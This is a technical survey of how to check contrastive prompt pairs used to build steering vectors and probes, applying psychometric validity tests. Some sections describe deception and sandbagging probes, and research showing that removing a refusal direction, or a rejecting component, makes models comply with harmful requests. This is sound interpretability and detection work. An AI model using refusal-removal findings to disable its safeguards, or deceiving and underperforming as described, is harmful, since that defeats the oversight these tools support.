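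Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, compared many statistics for finding bad questions. Their own is the signed isotonic $R^2$. For two questions, it finds the function that best predicts one from the other without ever decreasing, and measures the share of variance that this function explains. It then attaches a minus sign if the two questions are negatively related. A question's score is its average over all the others. This table gives the AUC of four statistics, the chance that a bad question looks more suspicious than a good one:

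| Statistic | High-school maths | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic $R^2$ | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Average correlation with each other question | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Correlation with the rest of the test | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| 2PL discrimination | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |

The 2PL was no better than a plain average of correlations on GSM8K, and clearly worse on high-school maths. When Hardy and colleagues repeated the comparison on random samples of 50 models and 200 questions, the signed isotonic $R^2$ had the best average rank. Fitting a full IRT model is therefore probably not worth the trouble if the only goal is to find bad pairs. Average correlations are simpler and need fewer respondents, and like the signed isotonic $R^2$ they work on margins without rounding. The 2PL is more useful for finding where on the trait scale each pair works, which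 can show, for example, that a set contains only easy pairs.

Hardy and colleagues also stress the sign of the relationship between questions. A statistic that measures only the relationship's strength gives a reversed question a good score, because its answers are highly predictable from answers to the other questions. Like the proof, their method assumes one dominant trait, so it may flag sound questions on a test that deliberately covers several.

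The results from the 192 models show this is a real risk for safety traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each of the eight benchmarks and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The evidence for at least two factors is strong, but some of their checks didn't support a third. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, so a set that mixed pairs for both under the name "safe behaviour" would measure two traits even if none of the pairs were faulty.

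They also found that one benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard, tended to rank models in the opposite order from two related benchmarks. Those two reward refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, so strict models do well on the first two and badly on the third. The average correlation among the three was −0.18, and reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised it to 0.78. The reversal also raised the rank correlation between the models' combined ranking and a ranking based on 25 well-chosen questions from 0.79 to 0.96.

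Their item response models can also flag respondents with improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions but passing hard ones. When the researchers told language models to be extremely cautious on only some questions, a statistic for such patterns caught 80 to 100% of the cases, with a false alarm rate of 10%. It caught only 35% when the language models were cautious throughout, because they looked like ordinary strict models. With personas, the same statistic could find characters that the model portrays inconsistently, but it would probably miss those that the model ignores altogether.

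### Which of these conditions pairs meet

The positive side of a pair serves as the correct answer, so swapped labels should have the same effect as a wrong answer key on a benchmark. Scoring pairs by margin requires no grader, which avoids a common fault in GSM8K, where the automatic grader could accept "$7" and reject "$7.00". However, the margin depends on length and fluency.

The benchmark studies could use dozens or hundreds of existing models as respondents, but someone building a steering vector usually has only one. Prompting that model with different personas adds respondents with little compute, since 48 pairs and 243 persona profiles need only 11,664 margins. However, these respondents all share the same weights, so they may amount to far fewer independent ones. Local independence is also doubtful for any set of pairs built from a few templates, and someone has to test whether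 the set measures one dominant trait.

Even if all these conditions hold, a flag means something different for a pair than for a benchmark question. A faulty question distorts a score, so removing it makes the score more accurate. A pair contributes a difference vector, whereas an IRT model describes answers, and the two can disagree, as the Qwen model without instruction training suggests. A researcher can measure how often they disagree by computing each pair's loading across personas and its item-rest agreement. A pair with a high loading and low agreement distinguishes honest characters from dishonest ones by their answers but adds little to the direction that the other pairs share.

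## Testing whether the pairs measure one trait or several

A set of pairs can be reliable and still measure two traits. For example, a set of 40 honesty pairs might have 20 about admitting unwelcome facts and 20 about admitting to being unsure, in a model that represents these as unrelated traits. Two pairs of the same kind have a cosine of 0.3, and two pairs of different kinds have a cosine of 0. Cronbach's alpha for the set is 0.87 and every pair has an item-rest agreement of 0.36, so neither statistic shows that the set mixes two traits. But the difference in means lies halfway between the two traits' directions, at 45 degrees to each.

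Psychologists use factor analysis to look for this problem. It explains the correlations among many items by a few underlying factors. The same arithmetic works on the cosines between difference vectors. Deciding how many factors are real is hard, because the usual test for questionnaires doesn't suit activations.

### Factoring the matrix of cosines

The researcher starts with a matrix $K$, where $K_{ij}$ is the cosine between the difference vectors of pairs $i$ and $j$. Each eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of weights over the pairs, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the set follows that pattern. For $N$ pairs, the eigenvalues add up to $N$. If the difference vectors were all orthogonal to each other, every eigenvalue would be 1.

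This table gives the eigenvalues for three invented sets of 40 pairs, each with 20 pairs of two kinds:

| Set | Cosine within a kind | Cosine between kinds | Largest eigenvalue | Second | Each of the other 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trait | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Two related facets | 0.3 | 0.1 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Two unrelated traits | 0.3 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

Each eigenvector corresponds to a direction in activation space, called a component. The loading of pair $i$ on component $k$ is

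$$\ell_{ik} = \sqrt{\lambda_k}\,u_{ik}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue and $u_{ik}$ is the pair's weight in the eigenvector. It equals the cosine between the pair's difference vector and the component. In the set with two related facets, all 40 pairs load 0.47 on the first component. On the second, pairs of one kind load 0.34 and pairs of the other kind load −0.34. This pattern suggests a shared trait with two facets.

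Loadings are harder to interpret when two eigenvalues are equal, as with the unrelated traits, because software may return any mixture of the two components. Psychologists therefore rotate the components until each item loads strongly on as few of them as possible.

Clustering is often easier to interpret. A common method starts with every pair in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. This method finds groups even in pure noise, so the researcher should check them on new data. One way is to cluster half the pairs, describe each group in words, and sort the other half by those descriptions without looking at the activations. The researcher then builds a direction from each sorted group. To estimate the underlying cosine between two directions, the researcher divides their measured cosine by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the related facets,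 ten new pairs of each kind would give a measured cosine of about 0.27 and reliabilities of 0.81, so the underlying cosine would be about 0.33.

A group that passes this check may still not be a facet of the trait, because pairs also group by template, answer word or length. The researcher should compare the groups with these features as well as with the rows of the table of specifications.

### Centring and the largest component

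Most PCA software first subtracts the average row from every row. If the rows are difference vectors, the average row is the difference in means, so centring removes what the pairs have in common. In the set with related facets, the eigenvalue of 8.7 disappears and 4.7 becomes the largest. Centring a questionnaire, by contrast, subtracts each item's average across people, which leaves the shared trait in place. An uncentred analysis is therefore suited to checking whether the pairs share a direction, and a centred one to studying how they differ around it.

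The two are related by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top = v v^\top + C$$

where $v$ is the difference in means and $C$ is the covariance of the difference vectors. The largest uncentred component lies close to $v$ only if the squared length of $v$ is greater than the variance along any other axis. A strong answer-word effect breaks this condition, which is why PCA on a balanced set can return "yes versus no".

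Published methods handle centring differently. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which popularised PCA on difference vectors, multiplies every second vector by −1 for behaviours such as honesty. The average is then close to zero, so centring removes little and the trait appears as variance. *EasySteer* (2025) describes two variants in its steering package. One subtracts each pair's midpoint from both activations, leaving $d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$. PCA on these gives the same components as uncentred PCA on the differences. The other variant applies PCA directly to the differences, and would lose the shared direction if the PCA routine centres them.

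Im and Li show what can go wrong by imagining an ideal dataset, in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector $v^*$. The difference in means recovers $v^*$ exactly. PCA on the differences can't identify a direction, because the differences are all identical. PCA on the activations themselves finds the direction in which the texts vary most, which in their illustration is nearly perpendicular to $v^*$. A classifier finds roughly the right direction but gives a vector that is too short.

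A similar problem appeared in their real data on corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, where the positive and negative activations differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the first component of the differences. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) similarly reports that, across 17 models, directions for word-level concepts tend not to lie along the axes where activations vary most. It is therefore safer to keep the difference in means as the direction and use the components to find out what else the pairs measure.

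### Parallel analysis

An old rule for counting factors keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, the average. It keeps too many, because some eigenvalues exceed 1 by chance even in random data. In 1965 John Horn proposed a correction called parallel analysis, which generates random data of the same size and keeps only the real components whose eigenvalues exceed those of the random data. A later version shuffles the values within each column of the real data instead of simulating new ones.

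The random data must resemble the noise in the real data. In *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020) show that shuffling fails when some rows are noisier than others, because it evens out the noise across rows. In their example with one true component, shuffling selected eleven. They flip the sign of each entry at random, which breaks up any pattern but preserves each entry's noise level. On a set of 5,000 quasar spectra, shuffling selected 133 components and sign-flipping selected four when each eigenvalue was compared with the random one of the same rank. A stricter test, which compares every eigenvalue with the largest random one, reduced the counts to one for shuffling and two for sign-flipping.

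Sign-flipping assumes that the entries are independent, but the coordinates of an activation vary together, which can change the cutoff a lot. The largest eigenvalue for 40 unrelated vectors would be about 1.2 if they were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, but about 2.5 if they were spread over 100. An eigenvalue of 2 would therefore pass the first cutoff even if it were noise by the second. The second cutoff is probably closer to the truth, given the effective number of dimensions reported in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*.

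When entries depend on one another in blocks, Hong and colleagues flip the signs of each block together. The equivalent here is to flip the sign of a whole difference vector, which swaps the two sides of a pair. Random swapping gives a useful baseline for item-rest agreement, but it can't be used to count components. Flipping turns $K$ into $SKS$, where $S$ is a diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s. Since $S$ is its own inverse, $SKS$ has the same eigenvalues as $K$, so the real eigenvalues can never exceed the random ones.

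In a centred analysis, flipping changes the eigenvalues but makes the cutoff far too high. The flipped vectors no longer share a direction, so centring doesn't remove the trait, which then adds variance. For the related facets, the largest random eigenvalue would be about 8.5, so the test would miss the real difference between the facets, which has an eigenvalue of 4.7.

### A baseline from texts on the same side

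A better baseline comes from subtracting two texts on the same side of the contrast, such as two honest answers. The result varies much as a difference vector does, but contains no consistent contrast between honesty and dishonesty. The following procedure is a proposal that follows from this reasoning, and no published study appears to have tested it on contrastive pairs:

1. Shuffle the $N$ positive texts, match them in twos and subtract one activation from the other in each match. Do the same with the negative texts. This gives $N$ baseline vectors if $N$ is even.
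2. Scale the vectors to length 1 and compute the eigenvalues of their cosine matrix.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times, and keep the real components whose eigenvalues exceed the largest baseline eigenvalue in at least 95% of the rounds.

Each text should appear only once per round. If two differences share a text, their cosine is about 0.5 even when the three texts are unrelated, which would create false components.

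The main weakness is that topics cancel within a real pair but not between honest answers to different questions. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) found that, across 21 combinations of model and target behaviour, paired differences spread over more directions than activations from the positive side alone. This suggests that baseline vectors from different questions would tend to concentrate in fewer directions, which would raise their largest eigenvalues and could hide weak facets from the count. Writing a second honest answer for half the questions and a second dishonest answer for the other half would fix this, because topics would then cancel in the baseline too.

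The same study warns that this kind of spread doesn't count the mechanisms behind a behaviour. That also applies to the participation ratio, a common estimate of the effective number of components:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The participation ratio is 13.7 for the set with two related facets, because noise also contributes to it. Scherbakov and colleagues found a ratio of about ten for their 1,036 concept vectors. The leading component closely followed the average of all the vectors, so a component shared by every pair in a set may not be specific to the trait.

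### Deception and the choice of instructions

In the largest study of whether a trait needs more than one detector, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each probe, they put the same factual statements after an honest instruction and after a deceptive one, and trained a classifier to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true.

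One study varied the instruction pair, the facts, the choice of tokens and the layer, and measured how much each contributed to differences in the probes' performance. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

Next they compared instruction pairs on ten deception datasets. Some pairs targeted one of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and others varied the framing. The table gives the mean AUC over the ten datasets:

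| Probe | Mean AUC | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Default instruction pair | 0.689 | Taken from earlier work |
| Best single probe | 0.721 | On 150 separate examples from three of the datasets |
| Best probe for each dataset | 0.797 | By the test results themselves |

The last figure is an upper limit on what choosing among these probes could achieve. No one could have reached it in practice, because picking the best probe for each dataset required the labels that a detector is supposed to predict. Chance also inflates it, because it uses the highest of many scores. If 16 probes were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score would still beat the average by about 0.05. Other probes can score higher, since those trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

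Natarajan and colleagues ran two tests of whether the best probe could be chosen in advance. They first picked the best probe on half of a dataset and checked it on the other half, where it ranked first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. This shows that the winners aren't just luck, but choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the deception in question. They then generated a new dataset for each type of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about three by chance, and beat the default for 12. These datasets came from prompting the model to deceive in a specified way, which is close to how the probes were trained, so real deception may be harder to match.

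Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is several things, and that developers should choose a probe for the kind they are worried about. The results could also mean that deception is one trait and some instruction pairs measure it badly. The 70.6% figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because good and bad wordings for a single trait would produce the same figure. The default instructions look like a poor measure, since they tell the model to *pretend* to be an honest or deceptive person, and the resulting probe often flagged harmless fiction. Each probe is also built from only one instruction pair, so it is closer to a one-item test than to a questionnaire.

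The best instruction pair differed between datasets, though, which is fairly good evidence that deception is more than one trait. A pair about lying under pressure did best on one dataset of models under pressure to lie, raising the AUC from 0.374 to 0.697, while concealment worked well for models that deliberately underperform on tests. But the 16 types of deception are probably not 16 separate traits. When the researchers clustered the probes by their scores on the same texts, the types formed four groups, and the scores of the six probes in one group had an average correlation of 0.85. Many probes also did well on the same generated datasets, which Natarajan and colleagues take as a sign of a shared signal for the intent to deceive.

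The gap between the best single probe and the matched ones may also make several detectors seem more necessary than they are. The researchers chose the single probe using only three datasets, none of them from MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure that supplied five of the ten datasets. They also compared instruction pairs one at a time, so a direction built from many pairs might close much of the gap.

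### Taking a direction apart

A researcher can also try to split the difference vectors themselves into parts, instead of grouping pairs. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 features on uncentred differences. They took thousands of responses from each of two datasets, such as unsafe and safe answers, and paired each positive token's activation with the most similar negative one, rather than using matched texts. A language model judge then described what steering with each feature did, and a filter kept the features that were relevant, distinct and consistent in their effects.

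Hiramatsu and colleagues judged each vector by how similar its effects were across 128 instructions. The autoencoder features that passed the filter were more consistent on average than the difference in means in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. However, the filter selects for consistent effects, so they ran a control that replaced the features with 16 randomly chosen difference vectors. The random vectors that passed were more consistent than the difference in means in five of the seven combinations where any passed. Averaged over those seven, consistency was 0.24 for the difference in means, 0.30 for the random vectors and 0.42 for the features. Filtering alone therefore accounts for about a third of the gain. The autoencoder also produced 36 usable vectors in total, compared with 13 from random selection.

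More features passed the filter when the researchers requested more. In the one combination they tested, 7 of 16 features passed, then 8 of 32, 18 of 64 and 33 of 128, and the concepts became narrower as the number requested grew. The count reflects how finely someone chooses to divide a trait, so it isn't a measure of how many traits the model has.

The method did reveal a problem in the "unsafe" direction, which included a tendency to reject harmful requests. At one layer of a Qwen model, steering with the full direction raised a score for complying with such requests from 0.018 to 0.057. Steering with the rejecting part removed raised it to 0.352. The effects were much smaller in the other three combinations of model and layer, where final scores were 0.084 or less. The first result still shows that averaging can combine parts that work against each other.

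### One refusal direction or many

Refusal is the best-studied behaviour that seemed to have a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews the debate. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction from a model's activations stopped it refusing harmful requests, and that adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues later separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing. A jailbreak could suppress refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Pairs that contrast harmful with harmless requests may therefore measure both harm recognition and refusal.

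*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for more directions by optimising them for their effect on refusal. In every model tested, it found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that still controlled refusal when combined in any positive proportions. This shows that refusal can be changed in many ways, but not that ordinary prompt pairs measure five traits.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a factor analysis of prompts. The researchers built directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing dangerous requests, declining tasks the model can't do and asking for missing information. Each direction was the difference in means between 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 that didn't. Cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and clustering separated refusals about safety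 from those about missing abilities or information.

Noise probably explains little of why the cosines are below 1. Varshney's split-half figures for a refusal direction imply a reliability of 0.92 to 0.98 with 32 prompts per side, although they come from a different model. But the cosines don't prove that the directions share a refusal component. Most of the directions were computed using the same pool of harmless prompts, and subtracting the same average from several unrelated ones can by itself give cosines of about 0.5.

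The steering results are stronger evidence that the directions share something. Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, with a similar trade-off between the two. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal. Some made the models cite safety, while others made them say they were confused or weren't human. Many tests used steering strong enough to make the models refuse almost everything, which would hide smaller differences between the directions.

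Removing directions gave different results. In the Gemma model, removing a direction for one kind of refusal stopped at most 14% of the refusals in a mixed set of prompts, while removing a direction built from all 11 kinds stopped 81%. The direction built from all 11 kinds also stopped the most refusals in the Llama and Qwen models, at 70% and 87%, though one of the single-kind directions reached 74% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues interpret this as a common core with parts specific to each kind of refusal, much like the set with related facets.

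### Splitting a set or keeping it broad

A broad direction points less accurately at each facet than a direction built for that facet alone. With unlimited pairs, divided equally between two facets whose directions have a cosine of 0.33, the difference in means has a cosine of 0.82 with each facet's direction. The cosine falls to 0.71 for two unrelated facets and 0.45 for five. An unequal split makes the broad direction less accurate for the smaller facet. If three quarters of the pairs belong to one of the two related facets, the cosine is 0.96 for that facet and 0.58 for the other. A researcher who wants a broad direction should therefore average the pairs within each facet, then average the facets.

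For steering, it makes sense to start with the broad set. The refusal results suggest that narrow directions mostly change the style of the behaviour, and that a broad one works better for removing it. Guérand and Nguyen (2026), in *Topological Steering*, argue for splitting because one average can dilute the relevant signal with unrelated groups of activations. They build a direction from each of several groups and combine them, but say their method gives up some effectiveness to be easier to inspect. A steering set is worth splitting if its parts have opposing effects, as in the "unsafe" direction, or if the goal is to steer only one facet.

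Splitting is more attractive for detection, especially when the developer knows which kind of deception matters. But running several detectors increases false alarms. Five detectors that each flag 1% of honest responses would together flag up to 5%, so each needs a stricter threshold. The comparison with a single broad detector should hold the total false alarm rate fixed and use labelled cases that were not used to choose the groups.

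Splitting the pairs by facet also leaves fewer pairs for each direction. If 48 pairs cover four facets equally and pairs within a facet have an average cosine of 0.1, each facet's direction has a reliability of only 0.57. Raising all four reliabilities to 0.9 would take 324 pairs in total.

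## Testing whether consistent pairs measure the named trait

A set of prompt pairs can give a reliable direction and form a single group without measuring the trait it is named after. Suppose every pair in an honesty set contrasts an instruction to be honest with no instruction. The direction could then mostly reflect whether the model was told how to behave, and a politeness set built the same way would give nearly the same direction.

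Psychologists met this problem in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what developers should check before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that the committee had to distinguish four kinds of validity. Predictive validity compares scores with a criterion measured later, and concurrent validity compares them with one measured at about the same time. Content validity is how well the items cover the subject, which a table of specifications helps to ensure. Construct validity matters when no criterion can stand in for the trait.

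Catching lies in a set of staged conversations is a useful test of an honesty detector, but a detector could pass by responding to evasive wording, and would then miss a fluent liar. Cronbach and Meehl proposed writing down predictions about what the trait should and shouldn't be related to, which they called a nomological network, and then testing them. For example, scores along an honesty direction should fall when a speaker lies, but not when the speaker is sincerely mistaken. They shouldn't depend on whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", and polite lies should score as low as rude ones. Confirming several very different predictions is stronger evidence than confirming the same number of similar ones.

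### Several traits in several formats

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table for checking many such predictions at once. It needs at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. A psychologist might measure outgoingness and conscientiousness by asking people about themselves and by asking their friends, then correlate the four sets of scores with one another. People's ratings of their own outgoingness should correlate strongly with their friends' ratings of it, and more strongly than with their ratings of their own conscientiousness. If the correlation with their friends' ratings is lower, the self-ratings probably depend more on how favourably people describe themselves than on either trait.

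For directions, each format of prompt pair counts as a method. A researcher could build directions for honesty, politeness and caution from each of three formats: one question under two opposing instructions, a question followed by one of two answer letters, and two written replies to the same message. That gives nine directions and 36 pairwise cosines. Nine cosines compare the same trait across formats, nine compare different traits within one format, and 18 compare directions that differ in both trait and format.

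A simple model, derived here, gives the values to expect. Write the direction for trait $t$ in format $f$ as

$$v_{tf} = \tau_t + \phi_f + e_{tf}$$

where $\tau_t$ comes from the trait, $\phi_f$ is what the format adds to every trait's direction, and $e_{tf}$ is everything else. Suppose the parts are at right angles, have the same lengths for every trait and format, and add up to a direction of length 1. Two directions for the same trait in different formats then have a cosine of $\|\tau\|^2$, and two directions for different traits in the same format have a cosine of $\|\phi\|^2$. This table compares two invented sets:

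| What the two directions share | Pairs that mostly measure traits | Pairs that mostly measure formats |
|---|---|---|
| Trait and format, with fresh pairs | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trait only | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Format only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows reliability, which is excellent in both sets. A researcher who worked in only one format would not see the difference.

A format adds to a direction only if its positive sides share a feature that its negative sides lack. This happens when A is always the positive answer, or when the positive side always includes an instruction and the negative side doesn't.

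The choice of comparison traits matters as much as the choice of formats. Politeness, confidence and factual accuracy test an honesty direction better than an unrelated trait such as mentioning animals, because honesty pairs could measure them by mistake. These traits may be related to honesty, so the cosines between their directions and the honesty directions can be above zero, but they should be clearly lower than the cosines between honesty directions from different formats. The researcher should correct all the cosines for split-half reliability before comparing them.

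Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, come close to such a matrix, with four states of a model in conversation: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. One method was a contrastive direction, built from a model's answers to 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite system prompts. The other was to ask the model for a rating, such as how happy it was from 0 to 9. They used both at every turn of 100 ten-turn conversations, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The ranges in this table cover the four states:

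| Comparison | Average association |
|---|---|
| Same state, rating and direction, with activations from before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Same state, rating and direction, with activations from after the question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Different states, both from ratings | 0.23 |
| Different states, both from directions, before the question | −0.10 |

The first two rows are regression slopes in standard deviations and the others are correlations, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the matrix fails the main test, because ratings of different states agreed with each other more than a rating agreed with the direction for the same state before the question. After the question, a rating matched its own direction better than the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and guessing would give 8. A more sensitive comparison with shuffled labels did show that ratings matched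 the right direction slightly better than the others.

A failed matrix doesn't show which method is at fault, but two other tests support the directions. Steering along them changed the responses enough for a judge model to pick out the happier or more focused one 63 to 97% of the time. Instructions to express a state also raised its score in all 32 combinations, significantly in 31. The ratings look worse, partly because asking for a rating changes what it is meant to measure. Asking for one moved the directions' scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last response moved them just as much. Someone validating honesty pairs should therefore record activations before asking the model how honest it is being, and shouldn't rely on its answer.

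### The competing-target test

A full matrix takes a lot of writing. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) proposes a smaller test, which compares a steering vector with one built the same way for a rival trait. The two traits were Kantian moral reasoning, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarian moral reasoning, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Either could support advising someone not to deceive a friend, but for different reasons, so the responses have to include reasons.

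The vectors were built from 64 dilemmas from two public benchmarks and tested on 32 others. Each pair presented the same dilemma with two different requests. The negative prompt asked for a decision and the reasons for it, while the positive prompt defined a framework and asked the model to apply it. The models were a Llama, an OLMo and a Qwen model, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the activations came from the last token at layer 20. Averaging, PCA and a classifier gave nearly the same directions.

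A larger Qwen model then scored every response for both frameworks. For each framework it gave 0, 1 or 2 points for using the right standard, for applying it to the situation and for using it to support the conclusion. The total divided by six is the framework score, $Y$. Let $t$ be the target framework, $\bar t$ its rival, and $v_t$ and $v_{\bar t}$ their vectors. The specificity of the target vector is

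$$\mathrm{Spec}(t) = Y_t(v_t) - Y_t(v_{\bar t})$$

If the Kantian and utilitarian vectors both raise the Kantian score from 0.5 to 0.7, the Kantian vector's specificity is zero. It would still look successful in a comparison with random vectors, because a random vector doesn't contain whatever the two requests have in common.

Xu and Sun report the average of the two frameworks' specificities. If one vector happens to be stronger overall, it biases the two values in opposite directions, so most of the bias cancels. The average also equals the mean of the vectors' selectivities, where selectivity is how much a vector raises its own framework's score minus how much it raises the rival's:

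$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Spec}(K)+\mathrm{Spec}(U)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Sel}(v_K)+\mathrm{Sel}(v_U)\big]$$

The unsteered scores drop out of the sum, which is why the two sides are equal.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, so they decided in advance that the smallest useful specificity was 1/12, or half of one rubric point. They concluded that a pair of vectors fell short only if the upper 95% confidence bound on specificity was below 1/12. Prompting served as the positive control because explicitly asking for a framework should separate the two scores.

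This table gives the results for vectors built by averaging. The last two rows use vectors at twice the length of the average difference vector, and the tone vectors come from requests for an optimistic or a pessimistic tone:

| Measure | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with defined frameworks, selectivity | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Framework vectors at low strength, specificity | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
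| Upper 95% bound on that specificity | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Cosine between the two framework vectors | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Framework vectors at double length, specificity | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tone vectors at double length, specificity | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Prompting separated the frameworks almost completely, but the vectors barely separated them. At the lowest strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced the same response word for word in 19 to 59% of matched cases. Any consistent judge would give identical responses the same score, which matters here because the scoring was imperfect. A second judge's Kantian scores correlated with the first judge's at only 0.22 to 0.34, although both judges led to the same conclusions about which vectors fell short.

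The low-strength result is weak evidence because the vectors were only a sixth to a half as long as the average difference vector and had so little effect on either score that they would look interchangeable anyway. The double-length results are more informative, but they come from just eight dilemmas and are less clear-cut. The OLMo vectors differed by more than the margin, but both lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more, and the responses lost quality. The Llama and Qwen results were too uncertain to place on either side of the margin. One Llama layer also reached 0.09, through the Kantian vector alone, but the layers around it did not.

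The geometry explains why the vectors are so hard to tell apart. Any two vectors split into a shared part $s$ and a part $d$ that separates them:

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d$$

If the vectors have the same length and a cosine of $c$, then $d$ makes up a fraction $(1-c)/2$ of the squared length of each. Cosines of 0.85 to 0.90 give 5 to 8%. The rest is shared by both vectors and mostly represents a request to apply some framework. This shared part resembled the effect of asking for an unnamed ethical framework more than that of adding an irrelevant paragraph of the same length. It also had a cosine of about 0.7 with the part shared by requests for an economic and a legal perspective, so it isn't specific to ethics.

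The tone vectors are the best evidence that the test can be passed. Their cosines were only 0.2 to 0.5, so if they are about equally long, 25 to 40% of their squared length is in the part that separates them. At double length, they exceeded the margin in all three models according to both judges. Even these vectors recovered only 25 to 40% of the separation that prompting achieved, so a vector that passes the test may still work less well than prompting.

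### Why deleting pairs wouldn't help

In the framework sets, every pair's difference vector contained the request to apply a framework as well as the framework itself. Deleting some of the pairs would not fix this problem, because the rest would still contain the same mixture.

Screening for agreement would again penalise a better pair. If the framework vectors had a cosine of 0.90 and there were no noise, a pair containing only $d$ would have an item-rest agreement of 0.22, compared with 1 for the original pairs.

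The fix is to rewrite the negative side of every pair. Contrasting a Kantian request with a utilitarian one cancels the shared request to apply some framework and leaves $2d$. When Xu and Sun tried this contrast, the new direction at its natural length recovered about a tenth of prompting's effect. A random vector as long as the framework vectors recovered at least as much, because random vectors of that length happened to favour the Kantian score. Stronger steering with the new direction recovered a quarter to four tenths of the effect before the responses deteriorated, while a random vector of similar length recovered at most an eighth. The better contrast therefore helps, but steering with a vector at one layer still doesn't match prompting.

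An honesty set that contrasts "answer honestly" with "answer dishonestly" avoids the worst version of this fault because both sides contain an instruction. Its pairs could still share a more general contrast, such as good versus bad character. To check, a researcher could build a second vector from "answer kindly" and "answer cruelly", steer with each vector separately, and score every response for both honesty and kindness. If the kindness vector raises honesty as much as the honesty vector does, the honesty pairs need a new contrast rather than fewer items.

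### Directions that follow the answer

A direction can also capture which answer the model gives instead of the trait behind it. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* describes an extreme case, in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another (entailment) or conflicted with it (contradiction). The model answered "entailment" every time, so it got all 4,957 contradictions wrong.

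To capture correct reasoning, the researchers built a vector from the difference between the model's average activations on questions it answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly. But nearly all the correct answers were on entailment questions and nearly all the incorrect ones were on contradiction questions, so the vector largely contrasted those two labels, which is the label-outcome confound. When the researchers applied the vector only to contradiction questions, accuracy rose from zero to 100%.

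*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* uses a check called cross-rule transfer, which applies the same vector to related questions that the model already gets right. A vector that improves reasoning should leave those answers unchanged, but accuracy on entailment questions fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 of 500 questions wrongly answered "contradiction". A vector from PCA caused a similar drop, to 44.2%. Two other results are more direct signs that the vector worked on the label. Adding a constant to the model's score for one label gave the same accuracy as steering on three other benchmarks. Steering only the final label token reproduced the whole effect, while steering only the reasoning before it had none.

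The evidence about weaker steering is inconsistent. According to the text, no strength corrected the errors on contradictions without causing errors on entailments, but a table lists perfect overall accuracy at three lower strengths. The collapse is therefore well documented only for the strength used in the main test.

The same check works for an honesty vector. The researcher collects situations where the model already answers honestly, half with "yes" as the true answer and half with "no", then steers toward honesty. If the "no" answers change to "yes", the vector is promoting the word "yes" rather than honesty.

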